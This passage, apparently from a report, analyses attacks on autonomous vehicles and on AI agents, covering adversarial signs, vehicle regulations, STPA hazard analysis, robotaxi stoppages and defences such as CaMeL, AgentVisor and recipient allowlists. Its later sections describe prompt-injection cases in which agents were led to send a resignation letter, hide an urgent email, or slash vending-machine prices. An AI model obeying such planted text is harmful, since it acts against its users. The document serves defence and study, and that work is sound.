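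*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), from the University of California, Irvine, reviews 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorts the attacks into eight types. It defines risk as the likelihood that someone will use a type of attack in real life.

They identified seven factors that affect an attacker's choice, but their first scores use only three: how easy the attack is to set up, how hard it is to notice, and how much it costs. Each factor gets 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where a higher number favours the attacker, and the score is the product of the three. For example, a patch is easy to set up (1), moderately hard to notice (2/3) and cheap (1), so it scores 0.67.

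| Type of attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a poster of a person | 1 |
| Patch on part of an object | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 0.07 |
| Projected light, laser or infrared light, or sound | 0.04 each |

The ranking broadly makes sense. A laser attack may succeed often in tests, but the equipment can cost about $10,000, is hard to carry and is easy to see, whereas anyone can print a poster.

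The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 1 for printed images does not mean that someone is certain to use them. Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and plan to replace them with results from a user study. They also left the success rate out of these first scores, so an attack that never worked could still score 1.

Chakraborty and Chen gave patches a high feasibility score because a person only has to put one in place, but Hamon and Junklewitz found in the laboratory that imperfections in printing and placing the patches severely limited the attack. Both judgements could be right, since almost anyone can stick a patch on a sign but few may get it to work. Analysts should therefore specify whether a feasibility rating covers only putting up a patch or also making it work.

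The 2021 paper *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* tests whether an attack would lead to harm, without rating its likelihood. It applies STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions, to a car with automatic emergency braking. The analysis found 15 hazard scenarios, and linking them to 11 types of sensor attack from earlier research produced 102 attack scenarios. In one, a patch prevents the camera from detecting a pedestrian.

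They then simulated a car driving at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who steps out from behind parked vehicles while an attacker jams the car's radar. Stronger or closer jamming made a crash more likely. In one case, the car could not stop in time when it relied on radar alone, but stopped safely when it also used its camera.

In the simulation, a car that accepted an object after two detections out of two crashed less often under attack than one that required nine out of twelve, but it sometimes braked too soon. Results like these help engineers improve a design, but they are less useful for deciding how much to spend on the improvement, because that depends partly on how often cars will need it.

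### Does UN Regulation 155 cover altered signs?

ISO standards are voluntary, but carmakers in many countries must comply with *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). This regulation, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets cybersecurity requirements for the approval of new vehicle types. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements correspond closely to those of the security standard ISO/SAE 21434.

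No entry in the regulation's list of threats mentions an altered sign or road marking. The closest is "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor", and the example given is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. Like a sticker on a sign, the magnet changes what the sensor measures without altering the software. But the entry is listed under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems. The matching countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop someone from altering a sign beside the road.

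For falsified driving data, the regulation's list suggests comparing data from different sources. This countermeasure would suit a sticker better, since a car could check the speed limit its camera reads against a map.

The list is only a minimum. The maker must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that also considers "any other relevant risk", and must find another suitable countermeasure if the listed ones are not enough. The approval authority must refuse a vehicle type if the maker has not done so.

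Whether an altered sign is a relevant risk depends on the definition of cybersecurity, which is protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The stronger argument is that it is a relevant risk, because the attacker exploits a weakness in the car's electronics to make the car unsafe. An authority could point out that the regulation defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and includes effects on the safe operation of the vehicle among the possible impacts of an attack. But the wording leaves room for a maker to argue that a sticker threatens no component, because the camera works perfectly. An additional entry on manipulated surroundings would settle the dispute.

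The regulation also requires approval authorities to employ people who know how to assess risks in vehicles. A footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples of standards they should know. An authority with such staff could ask a maker for both its safety analysis and its security analysis of the same camera.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover them?

The AI Act is much more explicit. *Article 15*, which the European Commission has published online, contains the Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

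Mud on a sign falls under paragraph 4 of Article 15, and a sticker made to mislead a model falls under paragraph 5. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers also distinguish between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unexpected changes in a model's output. The provider has to deal with both, so it cannot avoid responsibility for the sticker by classifying it as a security problem. Article 15 does not specify which of the provider's teams should do the work.

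However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The EU's vehicle approval rules are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Article 15, apply to high-risk AI in products covered by that section. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules.

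The amendment also postponed the requirements for the systems that Article 15 does cover. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products.

| Type of AI system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
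| High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028, through separate machinery rules |
| AI in cars | No direct application |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also links the August 2028 date to products in Section A. High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

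From December 2027, the provider of a new high-risk system that ranks job applicants will have to suitably protect the system against applications written to manipulate it. The maker of a self-driving car will have no such duty under Article 15, although a manipulated input could kill someone. Its duty will depend on how authorities interpret UN Regulation 155 and on what the Commission adds to the vehicle rules.

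### Ratings that go out of date

An attack's feasibility can change quickly. A rating of "medium" may depend on the need for rare expertise, but once someone publishes working code, others can use the attack without it. Much of the difficulty that Hamon and Junklewitz had came from missing details and faulty code, which a single good release could fix. They welcomed standard libraries of attacks because these make testing easier for people who are not machine-learning specialists, but the same libraries may also make attacking easier. In the tests of written signs, much of the search for effective wording was already automated.

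Defenders of TARA can reply that it was meant to be repeated. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to keep the risk assessment current, to monitor cars for new threats after registration, and to report the results to the authority at least once a year. These duties continue after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is in use.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) also called for continuous risk assessment and for testing AI components throughout their life. Attacks on the AI in cars were then limited to theory and controlled experiments, but the researchers warned that wider use of automation could quickly change this.

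The reply is convincing about the method, but a new rating does not protect a car already on the road unless the maker also changes the car. UN Regulation 155 requires such changes "within a reasonable timeframe", but only for threats that the maker itself has classified as needing a response. A maker that keeps a threat in a low category can repeat its assessment every year and never correct the weakness.

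Makers could make this harder to overlook by recording the reason for each rating. If feasibility is "medium" because nobody has published an attack on a particular camera, they should reassess it as soon as someone does, without waiting for the annual report. They should also rely less on feasibility when the possible harm is severe. A newly published attack can suddenly make a sticker easier to produce, but it doesn't change how badly a car can injure someone when it drives through a stop sign.

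## Analysing hazards without asking about intent

Engineers can analyse a hazard without first deciding whether an accident or an attacker would cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could lead to them. This approach suits two incidents in San Francisco in which people deliberately stopped driverless taxis without special equipment. Similar stoppages have happened when nobody intended them.

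### Traffic cones and a dead-end street

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel protested against driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), a car's lights would flash orange and the car would stay still until someone removed the cone. The group objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. The protests began shortly before a state commission voted to let the two operators, Cruise and Waymo, expand their services.

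A reporter from Mission Local (2023) went out with the group one night in July, when it stopped three cars. On its best night that week it had stopped about ten. Members said company staff could reach a stopped car within ten minutes. The group tried to leave cars with passengers alone, but members couldn't always see through the dark windows, and that night they approached a Waymo with a woman inside.

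Waymo called the protests vandalism, said the group misunderstood how its cars worked, and promised to report interference to the police. Cruise warned of traffic congestion. The city's transport agency did not endorse the protests either, but repeated its concern that disabled driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency services. The police had not yet said whether putting a cone on a car was a crime. They later announced an arrest for serial vandalism of driverless cars, but that case did not involve cones (SFPD, 2024).

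Neither company told KQED why a cone could disable its cars. According to Mission Local, the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, had found that ordinary objects could make open-source driving software halt abruptly or stop in the middle of the road, partly because its programmers had made it too cautious. Wan did not study the taxis.

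*Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) describes the second incident, which took place in July 2025. Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk on the city's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, or about $250 in all. Waymo eventually stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning.

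Walz called the prank a "DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attacks that overwhelm a website with requests. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, also treats it as a matter of cybersecurity. But Walz thought the prank was probably much like the end of a big concert for Waymo, so a company that wants to prevent such jams needs to prepare for both.

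### Commands based on a false belief

Older methods of hazard analysis focus mostly on parts that might fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA also covers accidents in which every part meets its requirements but the parts interact unsafely.

One example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft used its engines to slow its descent, and its software had to switch them off on landing. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated one of these signals as a touchdown and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers had known that the sensors would do this, but the software requirements did not mention it.

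STPA describes such a system as a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or software, gives commands and receives feedback about their effect. It uses the feedback to form a picture of the situation, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) calls its process model or beliefs, and chooses the next command based on that picture. For software, a "belief" can be as simple as a stored value for "landed". If the belief is false, a controller that works exactly as designed can give a disastrous command. A forged touchdown signal would have had the same effect on the lander as the accidental one.

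An earlier edition of the same course, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses and hazards.
2. Model the control structure, meaning who or what controls what, and with what feedback.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give such a command.

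### Working through the cone case

Leveson and Thomas's handbook recommends describing a loss without naming a component or a cause, according to a guide to the method by Eclipse, an open-source software organisation. For a taxi service, the losses might be death or injury, property damage, or people being unable to get where they need to go. "An activist disables a taxi" is not a loss in this sense, because it names both a cause and a component.

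A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. For a car with a cone on it, the main hazard is that it is standing where it could block an emergency vehicle. In the worst case, an ambulance with a dying patient comes up behind the car on a street with no other way through. The engineers do not have to estimate how often this will happen, though they would when rating exposure in a HARA.

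A simplified control structure for a robotaxi service has four controllers.

| Controller | What it can do | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steer, brake and accelerate | Cameras and other sensors |
| Remote assistant | Advise the driving software | The car's requests for help |
| Dispatch system | Send cars to passengers | Ride orders and the cars' positions |
| Police officer or firefighter | Move the car by hand, if the company has provided a way | What they can see, and the company's replies |

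Waymo's remote assistants answer specific questions from the driving software but do not drive the cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). In March 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43 cars.

In the third step, engineers consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The next table lists them for the driving software's command to stand still.

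| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software gives it when it is dangerous | The car stands still in the path of an ambulance |
| The software does not give it when it is needed | The car drives on towards a person who has stepped in front of it |
| The software gives it too early or too late | The car brakes only after it has hit the person |
| The software ends it too soon or continues it too long | The car moves off while someone is still in front of it, or stays put after the cone has gone |

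The table shows why the makers can't solve the problem by programming cars to keep moving. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Philip Koopman and William Widen, describes a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them underneath, when staying still would have been much safer.

The last step is to explain the unsafe command. In the cone case, the camera may have detected the cone correctly, but the software may then have drawn a false conclusion, for example that the road was closed or that an obstacle was touching the car. Or the software may have been right to wait but had no rule for an ambulance approaching from behind. A remote assistant who receives a question about a cone may not know that an ambulance is waiting. These explanations call for different remedies, so it is hard for outsiders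 to judge whether the companies have corrected the problem when they have not said why the cones worked.

The person who put the cone there appears only in this last step, as one of several possible causes. A child could have done it for fun, or a collision could have thrown a cone onto the car. The engineers would write the same requirement in each case: the car must not keep blocking an emergency vehicle, and if it can't move safely by itself, someone nearby must be able to move it quickly.

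A cone may be one of the less dangerous causes of a stopped car, since a paramedic who knows the cone is stopping it can lift it off. A car that has stopped for a reason nobody can see is harder to deal with.

### The same hazard with nobody to blame

San Francisco's emergency services recorded 55 cases of driverless cars getting in their way in the six months before August 2023, according to KQED. The cars blocked fire station driveways, ran over hoses and failed to move. The fire department's count later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, but the incidents delayed and distracted emergency crews.

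The unsafe control action in the first row of the table happened in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. After a gunman shot people in the city's nightlife district, a Waymo stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, got in after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the delay had no significant impact on patient care.

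This was better than waiting ten minutes for company staff. A local transport campaigner told The Texas Tribune that four years earlier the police could not get into such a car and move it. But a driver would probably have cleared the road in seconds, and a patient without a pulse might not have survived three minutes.

A safety measure can also cause the stoppage. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in nearly a third of San Francisco switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the replies came late and waiting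 cars added to the congestion.

In STPA's terms, the remote assistants gave a necessary command too late. Allison Drutchas, a lawyer for Waymo, similarly concluded in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) that the usual safeguard had been counterproductive, and that in such conditions a car should sometimes rely on its own assessment and proceed without a reply. Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

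Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis had blocked other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. The same weakness helps explain the dead-end prank. Each ride request was ordinary, and a dispatch system that considers requests one at a time has no basis for refusing the fiftieth. The missing feedback is the number of cars already in the street. Waymo imposed the missing constraint manually by closing the area to new rides.

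### What has changed since the cones

Waymo does not appear to have said whether a cone on the bonnet still stops its current cars. It can't simply make them ignore cones, because cones also mark roadworks. In June 2026 it began updating its cars after a recall over nearly the reverse problem. According to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, slows the cars when they may be in one, and improves their response to emergency vehicles there.

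In April 2026, California adopted rules that limit how long a stopped autonomous car may cause trouble, with some provisions taking effect later. Under the rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can electronically close an emergency area, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised.

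The department describes these duties as applying whatever has stopped the car, as a requirement written with STPA would. They would cover an activist's cone, a power cut and a mishandled U-turn. The override matters most for the cone, because a car can't leave when ordered to if its own software is keeping it stopped.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Older definitions of safety do not easily cover a car that stops for a cone. In ISO 26262, a hazard comes from malfunctioning behaviour, and harm means physical injury to people. If the designers wanted the car to stop for cones, it has not malfunctioned, and it has not injured anyone.

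Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. A constraint can be a limit on risk, as in the existing standards, or any other limit that the people affected by the system require. They suggest, for example, that a robotaxi should pull out of the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software calculates no danger of a collision. They also suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a street where an earlier one has got stuck, which would have kept most of the 50 Waymos out of the dead end.

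Koopman and Widen's definition of a loss also includes harm to society beyond injury and damage, and carries the note: "Allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred." If a patient dies because a taxi with a cone on it blocked the ambulance, the activists may well be guilty of a crime, but the company still has a car that can block an ambulance. Koopman and Widen warn that blaming someone else to avoid changing anything is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

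Under the note, a company can't remove an event from its safety analysis by showing that somebody else was at fault. Blame still matters to the courts, which need to know who put the cone there and why, and to the police, who can deter some people from doing it again.

A broad definition has drawbacks, because almost any inconvenience could count as a loss and different groups may demand incompatible constraints. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't foresee every such risk before their cars enter service. They also raise the question of how definitions of safety should relate to those of cybersecurity, but don't answer it.

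They would like their definitions added to UL 4600, a safety standard under which the maker of an autonomous vehicle builds a safety case for it. The standard already counts injuries and damage to property or the environment as losses, regardless of who caused them. A street full of empty taxis would not clearly qualify, though, because nothing is damaged and no one is hurt.

UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, gives examples of questions a safety case should answer, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian unexpectedly enters the road. Neither example mentions malice, but a maker that can answer the first has an answer whether a lorry splashed the mud or a prankster smeared it on. A maker may still read the question narrowly and consider only the lorry. UL 4600 lets the writers of the safety case define what "safe" means for their vehicle, and Koopman and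 Widen observe that companies mainly interested in compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation.

### Bringing attackers into STPA

STPA-Sec, the extension of STPA to security, changes only the last step of the analysis. Engineers identify the losses, hazards, control structure and unsafe control actions as before, but when they look for causes, they include deliberate ones. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity* (2019), Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts intentional losses as accidents and treats "hazard" and "vulnerability" as two words for the same thing.

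Supporters of STPA-Sec argue that defenders know far more about their own system than about the people who might attack it. The list of unacceptable losses is much shorter than the list of possible attackers, which is never complete, and a defence designed for one attacker may do nothing against another. If engineers make sure that a car can't block an ambulance for long, that protection works whether the cause is activists, pranksters, a power cut or something nobody has thought of.

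*SAFE and Secure* follows a similar principle. Its method separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so a late message counts as the same error whether a cable or an intruder delayed it. The method also combines an attacker model from security with the fault categories that safety engineers use.

For a carmaker, this approach largely avoids the dispute over which standard covers an altered sign. The team that designs a control loop is responsible for the constraints on it, whatever might break them. In the cone case, the people who design the driving software, the remote assistance and the dispatch system would be responsible. Security specialists would still be needed, but the safety team could not wait for them to establish a motive.

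Engineers already use STPA widely for cars and aircraft. Abbaspour and colleagues say it covers both faults (ISO 26262) and functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448), which makes it suitable for driving features that contain AI.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They wrote the handbook for the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. A longer list of scenarios also does not by itself make a system safer. Better evidence comes from cases in which analysts examined a system without knowing that it had already had an accident. In some of those cases, only STPA identified the cause.

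### An email assistant

An email assistant has the same kind of control loop, in which the inbox supplies the feedback. Possible losses include losing a job or a confidential file, or missing a deadline. One hazard is that the assistant can send a message in the user's name that the user does not want sent.

In OpenAI's test of Atlas, the agent took an unsafe control action, sending the resignation letter, because it falsely believed that the user wanted this. An attacker had planted the text, but the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose a colleague forwards a message, written for someone else, that reads "please send the attached contract to the client today". An assistant that sends the contract has made the same mistake. One constraint covers both emails: the assistant must not send anything that its user has not asked for. Developers can partly enforce this by limiting the assistant's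 permissions.

The hidden deadline in Gray Swan's contest is an unsafe omission because the assistant failed to report an urgent message. The user is a second controller who decides what to do next from the assistant's summary, and the attack also gave the user false feedback. An engineer who had drawn the control structure would notice that the user learned about the assistant's actions only from the assistant. The mail program could separately list every message the assistant had marked as read, and no planted instruction could alter that list.

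STPA is harder to apply to an email assistant than to a spacecraft. The lander's software stored a value for "landed" that an engineer could find and check, but a language model has no single place that stores what its user wants, so engineers can only infer this from tests of how the assistant behaves. Another difficulty is that STPA-Sec concentrates on commands, while much of the danger in an email assistant comes from where information goes. Analysts who use STPA-Sec have found it limited for systems built around data, and one group has proposed an extension that also maps how data flows between the parts.

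### Opponents who adapt

Security specialists can reply that attackers differ from causes such as mud on a camera because they adapt to fixes. If Waymo changed its cars to cope with cones, the activists could look for another object that would stop the cars. Analysts who treat the cone as just another odd object on a bonnet may therefore recommend a fix for cones and believe the problem is solved.

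This objection applies less to STPA than it first appears to. STPA's definition of a hazard assumes worst-case conditions, so engineers can't dismiss a combination of events just because it would rarely occur by chance. A constraint on the result, such as a limit on how long a car may block an ambulance, also still applies when the activists change their method.

The objection is more serious for the safeguards that enforce a constraint, because each gives an attacker something new to exploit. California's electronic closures help firefighters, but a forged closure could remove taxis from a district that needs them. A manual override lets a police officer move a car, but the company must ensure that a thief can't use it. Waymo's cars may now proceed at some junctions without a reply from a remote assistant. This is sensible in a power cut, but someone should check whether an outsider could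 trigger it at other times. Engineers who thought only about accidents would have little reason to look for these problems.

STPA also does not rank the scenarios it identifies. A company that has found a hundred must still decide which to address first. To do so, it needs some idea of which attacks are feasible and attractive to attackers.

Supporters of STPA-Sec answer that threat analysis comes later. The 2021 study of attacks on car sensors started with STPA and only then brought in known types of attack. Other researchers have paired STPA with a guide from the US standards institute NIST that helps analysts identify threats and judge the controls against them. Similarly, a security team doing a TARA could start from the unsafe control actions the safety team had found and rate how easily someone could cause each one.

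This answer is convincing only if the company carries out the second analysis and then returns to the first. Safety and security teams that work separately can write conflicting requirements, and a defence against attackers can itself create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in a part of Washington state where ferries carry many cars. The rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The devices worked as designed, but the movement of the ferries set them off. The rental cars could not drive off in port, and the whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

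## Retraining, restricting or supervising an agent with a known weakness

A company that knows its agent may obey a stranger's email can change the agent, limit what it may do, or leave the risky decisions to a person. The standard ISO 21448 lists the same three remedies for cars, under the headings "System modification", "Functional restrictions" and "Handing over authority". Training has made successful attacks on language-model agents much rarer, but only a restriction can protect equally well no matter how many times an attacker tries. Restrictions also stop the agent from doing some useful work.

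### Training against planted instructions

OpenAI trains its models to resist prompt injection by having another model attack them. It described this attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. In each round of training, a program picks an ordinary task, such as answering email or fixing code, and lets GPT-Red alter one piece of outside content that the defending model will read. GPT-Red earns a reward if it gets the defender to take a particular harmful action. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and also finishes the user's task, because a model rewarded only for resisting could score well by ignoring every email.

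As the defenders improve, simple attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find others. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders at once. The training took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. The company then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time.

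OpenAI reports three kinds of result for GPT-5.6 against indirect prompt injection.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's contest in late 2025 | None succeeded |
| New attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the contest's scenarios | Under 4 per cent of attempts succeeded |
| Strong attacks and whole sets of tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent |

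The zero is the least informative of these results, because the contest's participants wrote their attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. In the second test, GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6 and revise it before submitting. For part of the third test, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also kept all agentic coding tasks out of training. In the hardest of these tests, nearly half the attacks still worked.

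OpenAI ran the second test without the other safeguards in its products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may be weaker against an attacker who uses different methods. GPT-Red found more working attacks than people did against an older model, GPT-5.1, though OpenAI acknowledges that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried. GPT-Red also had less training with images and with attacks spread over several turns.

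In one test outside the laboratory, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The attack worked because the agent treated the messages as coming from an administrator. More training might have made the agent harder to fool, but a program that checked which account had sent each message could have rejected the false claim without relying on the agent's judgement.

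### What developers publish

Developers also report prompt injection tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* nevertheless concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. It criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed similar declines.

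Both accounts can be accurate, because a model may improve on one test and get worse on another. Customers therefore need the result for the kind of agent they plan to use, and the worst result matters more than the best.

The number of attempts an attacker makes also matters. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one had published attack success rates across a range of 1 to 200 attempts. OpenAI was one of the two that had not.

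Figures from different developers do not show whose model is safest. The result of under 4 per cent for GPT-5.6 is not comparable with the 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest. The scenarios were similar, but people made the attempts in the contest, while those on GPT-5.6 were made by GPT-Red, a model trained for the purpose that could practise on its target.

Carmakers can also retrain their systems by adding altered signs to the pictures a camera model learns from. The evidence that this works is weaker. The small 2026 test of defended sign classifiers showed an improvement, but it did not include stickers adapted to the defence.

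### Keeping a stranger's text away from decisions

Restrictions limit the damage when an attack fools the model. David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, recommends them in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers should assume that an attacker who controls text the model reads can use every tool the model can use, and should limit those tools with ordinary code. David C warns against relying on filters for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

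CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a related defence, describes them as a privileged planner and a quarantined model. The planner sets the steps and the quarantined model processes untrusted data, so an email can supply a date or a price but cannot add a step to the plan.

According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and a separate layer checks each use of a tool according to where the data came from. This gives finer control than isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, because if an isolated agent may send email, a planted instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible message. The paper also notes that some features of Python make a plan hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong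 guarantees about where data will flow.

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, leave the agent as it is and put a supervisor between it and its tools. The supervisor never sees the emails or web pages. It sees the developer's instructions, the user's request, the action the agent proposes and a short record of earlier steps, and it makes three checks:

1. Does this tool suit the assistant's role?
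2. Does the action serve the user's goal?
3. Do the details, such as the recipient of an email, match what the user specified?

If a check fails, the supervisor explains the problem and the agent gets one chance to propose something else. The system then carries out the revised action without checking it again. The checks are judgements about meaning, so they can handle loosely worded requests, but they can also be wrong. The supervisor is also partly exposed to the attacker, because the action it examines comes from an agent that has read the hostile text.

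Ying and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 0.65 per cent of the time against an agent defended by AgentVisor, and that the agent completed on average only 1.45 per cent fewer tasks than it did without the defence. They tested indirect attacks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, where six of the seven kinds of attack succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time even with no defence. The seventh succeeded 45 per cent of the time, so only that one really tested the defence. All seven used standard, hand-written methods, and none was designed to get past AgentVisor.

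### An assistant that may write only to named addresses

The simplest restrictions do not need a second model. Suppose a user picks Anna from an address book and asks an assistant to read the week's emails about a contract and send her a summary. One of the emails comes from an attacker, who wants the assistant to send the contract to an outside address. The restriction works in three steps:

1. Before the assistant opens any email, a small program records Anna's address as the only permitted recipient.
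2. The assistant reads the emails, including the hostile one, and writes the summary.
3. When the assistant tries to send a message, the program compares the recipient with its list. It lets a message to Anna through and refuses any other.

The program does not interpret the emails, so their wording cannot change what it allows. If the program works correctly and the assistant has no other way to send data out, an attacker who completely fools the model still cannot make it email the contract to a stranger, however many times they try. An assistant that can also open web pages needs a similar limit on its web access.

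The rule controls where messages go but not what they contain.

| What the hostile email tries to do | Does the rule prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Send the contract to a stranger | Yes |
| Put a false price in Anna's summary | No |
| Add private material to Anna's summary | No, but only Anna receives it |
| Hide an urgent message from the user | No |

The rule also fails if the attacker is on the list. For example, if the user asks the assistant to reply to a supplier's email and that email is hostile, the assistant may send private material to the attacker.

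The rule also makes some legitimate requests impossible. A user may ask the assistant to reply to everyone who wants a meeting, or to send an invoice to a new accountant whose address is in yesterday's email. In both cases the assistant has to take an address from an email, which the rule forbids.

David C favours a stricter principle, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to send email from the user's account, so an assistant that has read a stranger's email could not send any either. This would stop the assistant from sending Anna the false price, but the user would have to send every such summary personally.

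### What restrictions cost

The measured loss of usefulness varies widely with the design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One likely reason is that such tasks often depend on outside data. An agent paying a bill may need an account number that appears only on the bill.

The same paper suggests that much of this loss of usefulness is avoidable. Its system labels each piece of data with its source and carries the label over to anything computed from that data. With these checks always on, an agent using the system was about as useful as CaMeL with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. The researchers also proved a property called noninterference, which roughly means that untrusted data cannot affect a result the system labels as trusted, except by preventing the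 program from finishing. The proof covers the system's rules, but a developer still has to decide which results need that label.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured a loss of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo when a simulated person could approve some of the actions the system had blocked. It also describes attacks that limits on types of action cannot stop. In 14 cases, 78 per cent of those it sorted by cause, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. For example, a rule that allows an agent to make payments does not by itself block the wrong ones.

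Users can also restrict an agent themselves. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's account credentials (Fortune, 2025). In OpenAI's test, an agent in this mode could not have opened the mailbox, so it could not have sent the resignation letter or written the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

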